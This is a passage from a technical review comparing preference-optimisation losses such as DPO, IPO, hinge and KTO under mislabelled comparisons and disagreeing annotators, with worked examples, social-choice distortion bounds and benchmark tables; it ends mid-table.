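Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is the better one. With no labels flipped, models trained with the hinge loss ordered 89.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 57.6%, 58.3% and 68.8%.

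The first two falls are larger than the theory of flipped labels predicts, since with unlimited data the logistic loss would still produce the right order. The network probably memorised individual flipped labels, which it could do because each pair had one label and training ran for 100 passes. The sigmoid loss is less prone to this because its gradient, like KTO's, shrinks on records that the model gets badly wrong.

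They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers. These are the win rates:

| Loss | Anthropic HH, no added flips | Anthropic HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| DPO with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
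| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The correction made no difference, even though it was given the true flip rate. This fits the idea that shrinking gaps aren't the main problem in practice. The sigmoid loss was ahead by three points on UltraFeedback with no added flips, so either the original labels contained many mistakes or the loss has some other advantage. The language-model tests did not include SLiC, IPO or KTO.

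In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) tested IPO and SLiC alongside DPO. They trained Llama models on Anthropic's collections of statements about an AI's behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The models stayed accurate at higher flip rates when their internal representations separated the two kinds of statement well. Accuracy was less robust for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where the separation was smaller. All three losses followed this pattern.

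This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Im and Li count a prediction as correct if the gap has the right sign, so they can't detect that IPO's gaps shrink. Their theory gives every prompt the same two possible responses, which leaves out the conflicts between pairs that cause problems for the hinge. It also covers only early training, when gaps are small. Near a gap of zero, every smooth loss is almost a straight line, and so is the hinge inside its margin. Flipping a label then reverses the direction of a pair's update but barely changes its size, so flips mainly slow training down.

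*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear model with normally distributed features. Label flips unrelated to the features do not bias the direction of DPO's fit, so robust methods can improve only its scale and calibration.

### Mistakes that depend on the answers

People presumably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Im and Li, like *PORT* (2026), model this as noise by drawing each label with a probability given by a logistic function of the true reward gap. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a different steepness, so DPO fits it exactly after a change of β. The noise never changes which answer the majority prefers.

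Errors that favour one kind of answer are worse because they can reverse the majority preference. Suppose 70% of careful annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer one. The shorter answer then gets 0.7 × 70% = 49% of the votes. IPO, the hinge and DPO all put the longer answer ahead, and KTO on split pairs raises the longer answer and lowers the shorter one.

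Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested this with IPO among the methods. They added comparisons that favoured length to UltraFeedback and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their own method uses extra examples of the bias. It first teaches the model to show the bias whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, then uses the triggered behaviour to steer the main training away from it. With 30% biased data, the results on 150 prompts were:

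| Method | Win rate over the fine-tuned model | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 407 |
| IPO | 45% | 372 |
| DPO with Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 57% | 450 |
| Afzali and colleagues' method | 49% | 363 |

The correction for random flips produced the longest answers, as expected, since these labels weren't random. It also had the highest win rate, but that may only mean that GPT-4, the judge, is also biased toward long answers. IPO produced shorter answers than DPO here, but slightly longer ones with 50% biased data (426 tokens against 418).

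In a separate test, Afzali and colleagues reversed some labels so that they favoured harmful answers. IPO had lower harmfulness scores than DPO at all three levels of bias (3.34 against 3.51 at the lowest, 3.57 against 3.67 at the highest). Their own method scored lower still, at 2.54 to 2.94. IPO's advantage over DPO is small, and its loss has no means of distinguishing biased labels from honest ones.

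### How often annotators contradict themselves

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimated error rates from very low to nearly 50% in public preference datasets, and says that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Asking the same person the same question twice measures inconsistency more directly.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They again chose 74% of the answers they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better".

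A 20% flip rate on each occasion would produce exactly this 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Annotators who never make mistakes but have an 80% chance of preferring a each time they look would produce the same figure. Repeating the question therefore doesn't distinguish mistakes from weak preferences, and IPO's gaps need correcting only if the 20% are mistakes.

If disagreement comes from flips, the agreement rates for strong and slight preferences imply error rates of about 15% and 29%, which conflicts with the assumption of a fixed flip rate. IPO would then multiply strong preferences by 0.69 and slight ones by 0.41, and no single change of τ could correct both. With 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, though, the difference could be due to chance.

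Consistency also depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. That is good agreement, but if a developer uses a cutoff to turn ratings into approval labels, a one-point difference can change the label.

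Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some annotators have no preference to report and answer only because the task requires it. If these annotators choose at random, the effect is mild. Random choices on 40% of the records have the same effect as flipping the labels on 20%, because half of the random choices are right by chance.

However, their evidence from two datasets of human judgements suggests that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions rather than varying at random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those reversals may come from having fewer votes per prompt. But if the inconsistent answers do lean one way, neither correcting for a fixed flip rate nor using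 a symmetric loss will remove the bias.

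## Annotators who want different things

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. One reader wants a long summary and another wants a short one, and each would make the same choice again. Preference datasets usually pool their choices without recording who made each one, and each loss then fits a single set of scores to the pooled data. Even if every annotator follows a loss's choice model exactly, the pooled choices may not.

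### Averaging the response curves

If each annotator's probability of picking a over b is the same linear function of their own utility gap, the pooled probability is that function of the average gap. Suppose the probability is ½ plus the gap, which is IPO's curve with τ = 1. For 70% of annotators the gap is 0.1, so they pick a 60% of the time. For the other 30% it is −0.4, so they pick a 10% of the time. Together they pick a in 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% of comparisons. The average gap is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.05, which also gives a probability of ½ − 0.05 = 45%. IPO's scores therefore measure average utility for this population. No other kind of response curve has this property for every mix of people.

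The pooled share reflects the average utility gap between a and b only while every annotator's gap is between −0.5 and 0.5, where the choice probability is linear. If 90% of annotators have a gap of 0.1 and 10% have a gap of −2, the minority never picks a, just as if its gap were −0.5. The pooled share for a is then 54%, although average utility favours b by 0.11.

The logistic curve has no straight section, so pooling annotators changes its shape. Suppose every annotator follows Bradley–Terry. Half are indifferent between three answers, while the other half put a three units above b and b three units above c. In the pool, 73% prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c and 75% prefer a to c. From the first two figures, Bradley–Terry would predict 88% for the third. These annotators disagree only about how much the answers differ, not about their order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*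 (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

Pooling can also reverse the direction of a preference. Suppose 70% of annotators have a utility gap of 2 in favour of a, and 30% have a gap of 20 in favour of b. The majority picks a 88% of the time and the minority almost never does, so a wins 62% of the comparisons. But average utility favours b, by 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.6. If the minority's gap were 3 instead of 20, a would win 63% of the comparisons and would also have the higher average utility, by 0.5. Between the two cases, a's win rate changes by about one percentage point while the difference in average utility changes by 5.1, because the logistic curve is already almost flat at a gap of 3.

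The table shows how each loss handles the 62%, given a uniform reference policy over the two answers. DPO uses β = 1, the hinge uses δ = 1 and IPO uses τ = ¼. KTO uses equal weights, with the pairs split into separate labels.

| Training | Gap in favour of a | Policy produces a |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 62% |
| IPO | 0.47 | 61% |
| Hinge | 1 | 73% |
| KTO | no limit | 100% |
| RLHF on average utility (β = 1) | −4.6 | 1% |

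All four losses favour the wrong answer by this standard. The hinge and KTO losses do the most harm because they treat a 62% majority like a nearly unanimous one.

### Counting votes when disagreement is symmetric

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar example, in which 70% of users gain a little from an answer and 30% lose an amount M. A fitted Bradley–Terry model favours the answer however large M is. They explain this with a formula for the case where utility is linear in an answer's features and the feature differences between answers are normally distributed. The fitted preferences are then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose one answer over the other. People who waver therefore count for much more than people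 with firm views. In the 70/30 example, the variance is 0.105 for somebody in the majority and about 0.000000002 for somebody in the minority.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, applies Manski's maximum score method to the mixed population, so it counts only how many recorded choices agree with the scores. By the main theorem, with unlimited data this recovers the order of average utilities, provided that people's deviations from the average are symmetric. If two answers have equal average utility and the differences of opinion are symmetric, each person who leans one way has a counterpart who leans equally far the other way, so each answer is chosen half the time. Raising one answer's utility for everybody then makes it the majority choice. For linear utilities, the estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

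The symmetry has to hold for differences between answers, which is a slightly stronger condition than the general theorem's assumption that opinions about each single answer are symmetric. Suppose three equal groups rate answer a at −1, 0 and 1 relative to its average, and rate b at 0, 1 and −1 relative to its own. Opinions about each answer are symmetric, but if the two averages are equal, the gaps between a and b are −1, −1 and 2. Logistic annotators then pick b 53% of the time, and a would still lose if everybody valued it very slightly more, even though its average would then be higher. The version for linear utilities avoids this because its symmetry applies to a person's whole vector of preferences.

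Symmetry also fails in the paper's motivating example, where a 70% majority has a small gain and a 30% minority has a huge loss. Counting votes therefore picks the same wrong answer as Bradley–Terry.

Aouad and colleagues smooth this count with a logistic curve that they steepen during training. They warn that a hinge would "essentially revert" to the standard method. This is wrong for a single pair, since the hinge and the vote count target the same direction, but the warning is fair when there are many answers, because the hinge no longer follows every majority.

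The experiment used 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", each a summary of one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the person would prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Aouad and colleagues fitted a linear utility to each twin and treated the average utility as the true utility. Symmetry did not hold exactly.

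| Spread of preferences | Standard method disagrees with average utility | Sign estimator disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| as estimated | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The text reports an improvement of about 40%, but the figures in the first row give 29%. The angle between the estimated and true preference vectors fell from 63° to about 42°, which is still a large error. A rival method that sorted users into two groups did better than the standard one but worse than the sign estimator, even though it was given information about which choices came from the same user. The twins disagreed only mildly, since two of them differed by an average of 10 percentage points on the same pair. They may well be more alike than the people they stand for.

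### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

More data of the same kind would not solve the 70/30 problem. A population where everybody has a gap of 0.47 in favour of a also chooses a 62% of the time. The two populations produce identical records for this pair, yet average utility favours a in one and b in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any continuous response curve, no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. The sign estimator avoids this limit only by assuming symmetry.

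Their example about summaries shows how the losses diverge when the vote is close. Three equally large groups rate summaries as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries are the worst on average, but Bradley–Terry annotators prefer them to each of the others 50.3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues conclude that DPO promotes mediocrity, but with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO would produce medium summaries only 33.6% of the time, against 33.2% for each of the others. IPO with τ = ¼ would do about the same. From the same votes, the hinge with δ = 1 would produce medium summaries 58% of the time, and KTO with equal weights would eventually produce only medium ones.

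Noisier annotators can make the ranking better. In another of the paper's examples, two groups of equal size rate three answers 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4, so the second answer has the highest average. DPO ranks the first answer on top. If rating gaps affect the annotators' choices half as much, DPO ranks the second on top, because most gaps then fall on the nearly straight part of the curve.

The paper shows that knowing when the same person labelled two pairs makes it possible to estimate how much people's utilities vary and to add a correction to DPO. In a simulation with three groups and 40 possible responses, plain DPO favoured the compromise in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility.

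If every group labels every pair, a developer can recover average utility exactly by keeping only the unanimous records and applying a rescaled DPO loss. This works because, under Bradley–Terry, a person with gap g picks a with odds e^g. If several people choose independently, the odds that all pick a rather than all pick b are e raised to the sum of their gaps. The paper's main theorem is that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must ignore every record on which the groups disagree.

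Getting a unanimous record can take millions of attempts. If the 70/30 population consists of ten equal groups, seven with a gap of 2 and three with a gap of −20, they all agree on b about once in three million attempts and practically never agree on a. The unanimous records point to the right answer, but they are too rare to collect in practice.

Shirali and colleagues tested the method by relabelling Anthropic's chat data with three invented groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on one random group's label per pair agreed with average utility on 67.4% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7%. For each pair, they redrew the three groups' choices until all three agreed, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of discarding pairs on which the groups disagree. As an alternative, they suggest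 training a reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data, which uses every record but requires several models.

Response times might make up for the missing annotator identities. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If response times are ignored, the model's choice probabilities are exactly Bradley–Terry. Stronger preferences lead to faster decisions, and under the model somebody in the 30% minority above would decide about 7.6 times as fast as somebody in the majority. The paper derives a weight for each response time such that the weighted average of the choices equals the average utility gap, whatever the mix of people. The method matched one that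 was given the true threshold, both on synthetic data and on people's choices between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later.

Answers from a language model are a harder case, because annotators spend most of their response time reading the two long texts. The paper discusses how to adjust for time spent taking in the options, but standard preference datasets don't include response times.

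### How bad the worst case is

Theorists measure the loss from using votes instead of utilities with *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the answer or policy chosen. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks x over y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger k makes people more likely to pick the answer they value more. With k = 5, somebody who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

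If each person makes one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many answers. For k = 5 this is 2.5. The proof uses a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, and a large majority who slightly prefer every other answer to the special one. The group sizes make every vote come out 50–50, so the data can't identify the special answer. But the minority's votes lie on the flat part of the curve, where a full unit of utility buys less than half the votes it would at the steepest part, so the special answer is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other.

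Choosing the answer with the highest average win rate, as IPO does when the drift penalty is negligible, can do worse than this. For large k its distortion is at least about k, and the paper's upper bound grows with k². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound to twice the formula above, from 6.4 to 5.1 at k = 5 and from 100 to 20 at k = 20. The same bound covers the *Copeland rule*, which picks the answer that beats the most rivals and ignores by how much. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers use this rule when they reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting Bradley–Terry. SLiC-HF's ranker does something close to it, so discarding the size of each majority adds little to the worst-case distortion.

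These guarantees no longer hold when training must stay near a reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* constructs a case in which nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that the reference policy hardly ever produces. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. A tiny minority who love b can give it slightly more wins over c than a has, although a is far better on average. The constraint keeps the policy from moving to c, so it moves to b, and the distortion grows exponentially with k. The paper proves this for RLHF and DPO. IPO fails in the same way because b also has the higher average win rate.

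Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, reaches the lower bound exactly, even with a reference policy. No comparable bounds seem to exist for the hinge loss or for KTO. All the bounds describe worst cases, so they are little help in estimating how much average utility is lost on a typical dataset.

### Cycles without confused annotators

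Pooling annotators who each have a clear ranking can produce a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, with utilities 2 apart between neighbours, and everyone follows Bradley–Terry. In the pool, 59% prefer a to b, 59% prefer b to c and 59% prefer c to a. Each answer's average win rate is 50%, so DPO, IPO and KTO with equal weights leave the policy at the reference, and so does the hinge if it starts there. This does no harm, because the answers also have equal average utilities. Cycles become a problem when the answers differ in quality, as in the table of four answers from Azar and colleagues.

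One person's different criteria can act like different voters. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) model each choice as a majority vote among several independent judgements. With three judgements, the model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities among three options, including cycles of any strength. They also prove that no parametric choice model with a concave log-likelihood can represent a cycle, so training a model that can is not guaranteed to avoid poor local optima. Their tests used recommendations, video games and elections.

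For language models, the evidence on cycles is mostly theoretical. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof covers annotators whose rankings are completely random and those who follow a Luce-type model. But finding a cycle among hundreds of answers is weak evidence of a problem, because the cycle may involve only poor answers that the policy would avoid anyway.

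*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on four sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from UltraFeedback. It constructs the cycles by changing the criterion between pairs, for example comparing one pair of answers on honesty and the next on helpfulness. A model can learn these cycles, but they aren't evidence that any person expressed one. Few studies have measured cycles in people's own comparisons of model answers.

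Disagreement is easier to observe. When Ethayarajh and colleagues had people judge answers that GPT-4 had also judged, individual human verdicts matched GPT-4's 69% of the time for the KTO model and 66% for the DPO model. These figures give only a rough idea of how much people differ, because some of the mismatch is surely error and the comparison is with GPT-4 rather than between people.

### Does KTO protect the majority?

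Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles contradictory preferences better than DPO in the worst case, and their Theorem 4.3 is the main support for this. A share p of annotators, more than half, prefers a to b, and these are the only two answers. The theorem says that DPO's optimal policy produces b more often than a if

p^(1/β) × π_ref(a) < (1 − p)^(1/β) × π_ref(b)

while KTO's update, with equal weights, makes a more likely relative to b.

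Both statements are true, but one is about where DPO ends up and the other is about which way KTO moves. If p = 60%, β = 1 and the reference policy produces b twice as often as a, DPO also moves towards the majority's answer, raising a's share from 33% to 43%. But its target is relative to the reference policy, so b remains more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's implied reward ranks a above b.

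With τ = ¼, IPO also raises the probability of a from 33% to 43%, which leaves b ahead. The log-ratio hinge with δ = 1 would raise it to 58%, but it too would leave b ahead if the reference policy favoured b by five to one.

KTO and DPO do differ in their final policies. With two answers and equal weights, KTO always pushes the policy towards the majority's answer, a, so a long enough run would make a more likely than b from any starting point. This happens because KTO has no lasting penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A developer who wants DPO to behave similarly can lower β. At the common setting of β = 0.1, the reference policy has to favour b by 58 to 1 before DPO leaves a 60% majority's answer less likely than b. For a 51% majority, 1.5 to 1 is enough.

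The result also depends on the equal weights. If λ_D = 1, λ_U = 2.25 and 60% of annotators prefer a to b, both answers fall below KTO's cut-off, so training pushes both down. If the reference policy also makes b more than 3.2 times as probable as a, the first update increases b's share, the outcome the theorem was supposed to rule out.

The theorem concerns a split vote between two answers, where the majority's answer isn't always the better one. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it as a result about intransitive feedback, but two answers can't form a cycle. In the 70/30 example, KTO does worst because it favors the majority's answer. In their impact statement, they concede that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness, including John Rawls's, which gives priority to whoever is worst off.

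### Is average utility the right target?

The case for average utility rests largely on a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles, and society's, satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society's preferences treat everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Shirali and colleagues add an argument specific to preference data. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of one person's utilities, but a weighted sum gives the same ranking whatever these constants are. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off group depends on the constants, because they affect which group is worst off.

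The most serious objection is that gaps from different people may not be in the same units. In all these examples, a gap of 20 means only that somebody chooses very consistently. A copy editor may reject a misplaced comma every time without caring much about it, while a patient may waver between two pieces of medical advice that matter enormously to them. Adding up gaps across people assumes that everybody has the same amount of noise per unit of utility. Echenique and colleagues state this assumption explicitly by giving all annotators the same decision threshold, which amounts to using one steepness for everyone's logistic curve. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply this assumption, because its utilities come from choices between gambles, and even those need a further assumption before they can be compared across people.

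An average can also hide the fact that a model serves some people badly. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, criticize average win rates for this too, because an answer that one part of the population loves and another hates can score the same as one that everybody finds acceptable. They propose training on risk measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. Shirali and colleagues, who use average utility throughout, accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and that it may sometimes be better to define the goal by choice probabilities instead of utilities.

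IPO's objective is already an average win rate, so no one can count for more than one full vote in a comparison, however strongly they feel or however consistently they choose. Halpern and colleagues write that the rule favours compromises that no group strongly opposes, and report the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. The medium-length summary fits both descriptions, since it has the lowest average utility of the three and is the only one that no group ranks last.

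## What training comparisons show about the choice models

Researchers usually compare preference losses by training a model with each one and checking which model's answers win more often. A win supports a loss's choice model only if the choice model caused the win. This requires that training push the score gaps far enough for the response curves to differ, and that the losses otherwise be the same. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

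### Why the losses start out alike

When training begins, the policy equals the reference policy, so every gap is zero and so is KTO's z₀. DPO, IPO and the log-ratio hinge all push the chosen answer's score up as strongly as they push the rejected answer's score down. KTO does the same on split pairs with equal weights. The first update therefore differs between these losses only in size, and changing the learning rate can make up for that.

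The losses separate as the gaps grow. Tang and colleagues study this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth loss near zero by a constant, a term in s and a term in s². For DPO,

−log σ(βs) ≈ log 2 − βs/2 + β²s²/8

The second term rewards a larger gap. The third penalises gaps in either direction, which keeps the policy close to the reference. Apart from a constant, the right-hand side equals (β²/8)(s − 2/β)², which is IPO's loss with τ = β/4 and so a target gap of 2/β. With β = 0.1, the target is 20.

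The hinge loss and KTO's sigmoid have no s² term at zero. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives the hinge's slope as −1 below the margin and 0 above it. The sigmoid curves in opposite directions on either side of the reference point, so it is almost straight near that point. The table shows the size of each loss's slope on a record, as a share of its initial size. IPO and the hinge have a margin of 2/β. For KTO, the first column is β times the distance an answer has moved from z₀ in the direction of its label.

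| βs | DPO | IPO | Hinge | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 100% | 94% |
| 1 | 54% | 50% | 100% | 79% |
| 3 | 9% | −50% | 0% | 18% |

If most gaps stay below 1/β, a training run will show hardly any difference between DPO's curve and IPO's. The hinge and KTO curves diverge from those two at smaller gaps, because their push to widen the gap doesn't weaken until the gap is larger. At a gap of 3/β all four curves differ, and IPO reduces the gap between the two answers.

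### Similar results once β is tuned

Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses, including the logistic, squared and hinge losses. They tried a range of values for β and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to evaluate each model every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps. As the models moved further from the starting policy, their win rates rose and then fell. The curves of win rate against KL divergence looked much the same for every loss, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences.

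The best β depended on the loss. It was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and around 10 for most of the others. The expansion explains only part of this. In Tang and colleagues' notation, it predicts that the exponential loss needs the same β as the squared loss and that the logistic loss needs twice as much. But the exponential loss allowed about as much drift as the logistic one. Their other explanation fits better. When the gap is large, the squared loss pushes it back down and the truncated version stops changing it, while the logistic and exponential losses still weakly push it up.

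In a second experiment, PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries. The best β was between 0.1 and 1 for every loss, and the peak win rates were again similar. Changing the judge and set-up thus changed the best β about as much as changing the loss had.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and the log-ratio hinge at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With a weak drift penalty, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data. DPO and the hinge performed similarly. IPO drifted less at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

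This result doesn't support the straight-line choice model, even though it appears to favor IPO. Their version of IPO has a target gap of 1/β, whereas the target in DPO's expansion is 2/β and DPO itself keeps widening the gap beyond that. The model should therefore drift less under IPO than under DPO at the same β, whatever the annotators are like. A fair comparison would match the amount of drift, as Tang and colleagues do with their curves.

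Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often each policy's score gaps agreed with the recorded choices. For DPO and the hinge loss, this accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. A loss could therefore describe annotators' choices more accurately without producing better summaries, so win rates are a poor way to find out which choice model is right.

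### KTO's comparisons with DPO and SLiC

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO, SLiC, conditional fine-tuning and an offline version of the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Conditional fine-tuning marks each training answer "good" or "bad" and then asks the model for a good one. The offline PPO used a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. The comparison covered four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion), all trained on a combination of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the texts that fine-tuning would have used as targets.

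DPO and offline PPO matched or beat the other two at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on fine-tuning alone.

SLiC's weaker results can't be attributed to the hinge, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used the original SLiC, whose raw log-probability score, cross-entropy term and lack of a reference policy could each explain the difference from DPO. The result for offline PPO is more informative. Its rewards contain no model of how annotators choose, yet it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, so the Bradley–Terry assumption probably wasn't what made DPO work on the smaller models.

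KTO and DPO did about equally well in GPT-4's judgement when applied after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning first, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. But in these runs the DPO-trained models gave much longer answers, rambled and invented whole conversations. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the two losses affect a model that hasn't been fine-tuned than of how annotators choose.

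The largest difference came on school mathematics. After training on UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model scored:

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |

DPO barely changed the model's scores, so its settings may have been poor for these tasks. The learning rate probably doesn't explain KTO's lead, because most of the experiments used DPO's default rate for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times that rate. But KTO also differs from DPO in its single labels, its reference point and the way its gradient fades. In KTO's ablations, another version with the same 50% cut-off did badly.

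A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a set of human-rated conversations called OpenAssistant, had a win rate of 60.0% with DPO and 65.2% with KTO. Keeping only one answer per prompt removed 72% of KTO's training data, but its win rate was still 63.1%. The 90% confidence intervals extend nearly four points either way, so all three overlap.

### Models that rank pairs wrongly

Training may stop long before the model reaches the gaps that the best-fit curves describe. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tests how often a trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For well-known models trained with DPO or RLHF, ranking accuracy was below 60% on common preference datasets. On the AlpacaFarm data, four such models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. Adjusting for length raised the accuracy to 53% or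 54%.

The trained models ranked far fewer pairs correctly than an optimal model would. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry, the DPO derivation gives the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would assign. At the middle of the range of β values tried, such a model would rank 93% to 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly without any adjustment for length. But when a Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

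DPO and IPO can both reduce their loss on a pair without making the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one, because both losses measure change from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one's. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the chosen answer becomes the more probable one. With IPO, the target margin, 1/(2τ), also has to exceed 20. If only 70% of annotators prefer the chosen answer, IPO's loss is lowest when the log-probability gap has changed by 0.4 times the margin, so the margin has to exceed 50 and τ has to be below 0.01. Even with a wide enough margin, training can stop before the chosen answer becomes more probable.

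Newer models have the same problem. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO ordered 55.9% of pairs correctly. Adding a small fine-tuning term, much like the one in the original SLiC, raised this only to 56.3%, but it raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 24.3% to 26.1%. Such a term can therefore raise a benchmark score by nearly two points without changing the choice model.

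### Tuning every loss alike

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful comparison of this kind in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained the same fine-tuned starting models with eight losses, including DPO and IPO. For each loss they searched at least six values of β and, in most cases, several learning rates. They did not test KTO, but they did test APO-Zero, which on paired data differs only by a constant from KTO with equal weights and z₀ fixed at zero.

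The table gives the best result for each loss. GPT-4o judged the summaries. ArenaHard is a benchmark that uses an AI judge to evaluate responses to difficult prompts. The mathematics scores are averages over six tests with checkable answers.

| Test and model | DPO | IPO | APO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| ArenaHard, Llama 8B | 19.0% | 19.1% | 17.3% |
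| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 32.8% | 32.3% | 30.8% |

DPO and IPO are never more than about half a point apart, although one assumes a logistic curve and the other a straight line. The tuned settings suggest why. If the expansion is a good guide, the best margin for IPO should be close to DPO's 2/β:

| Training data and model | DPO's 2/β | IPO's margin |
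|---|---|---|
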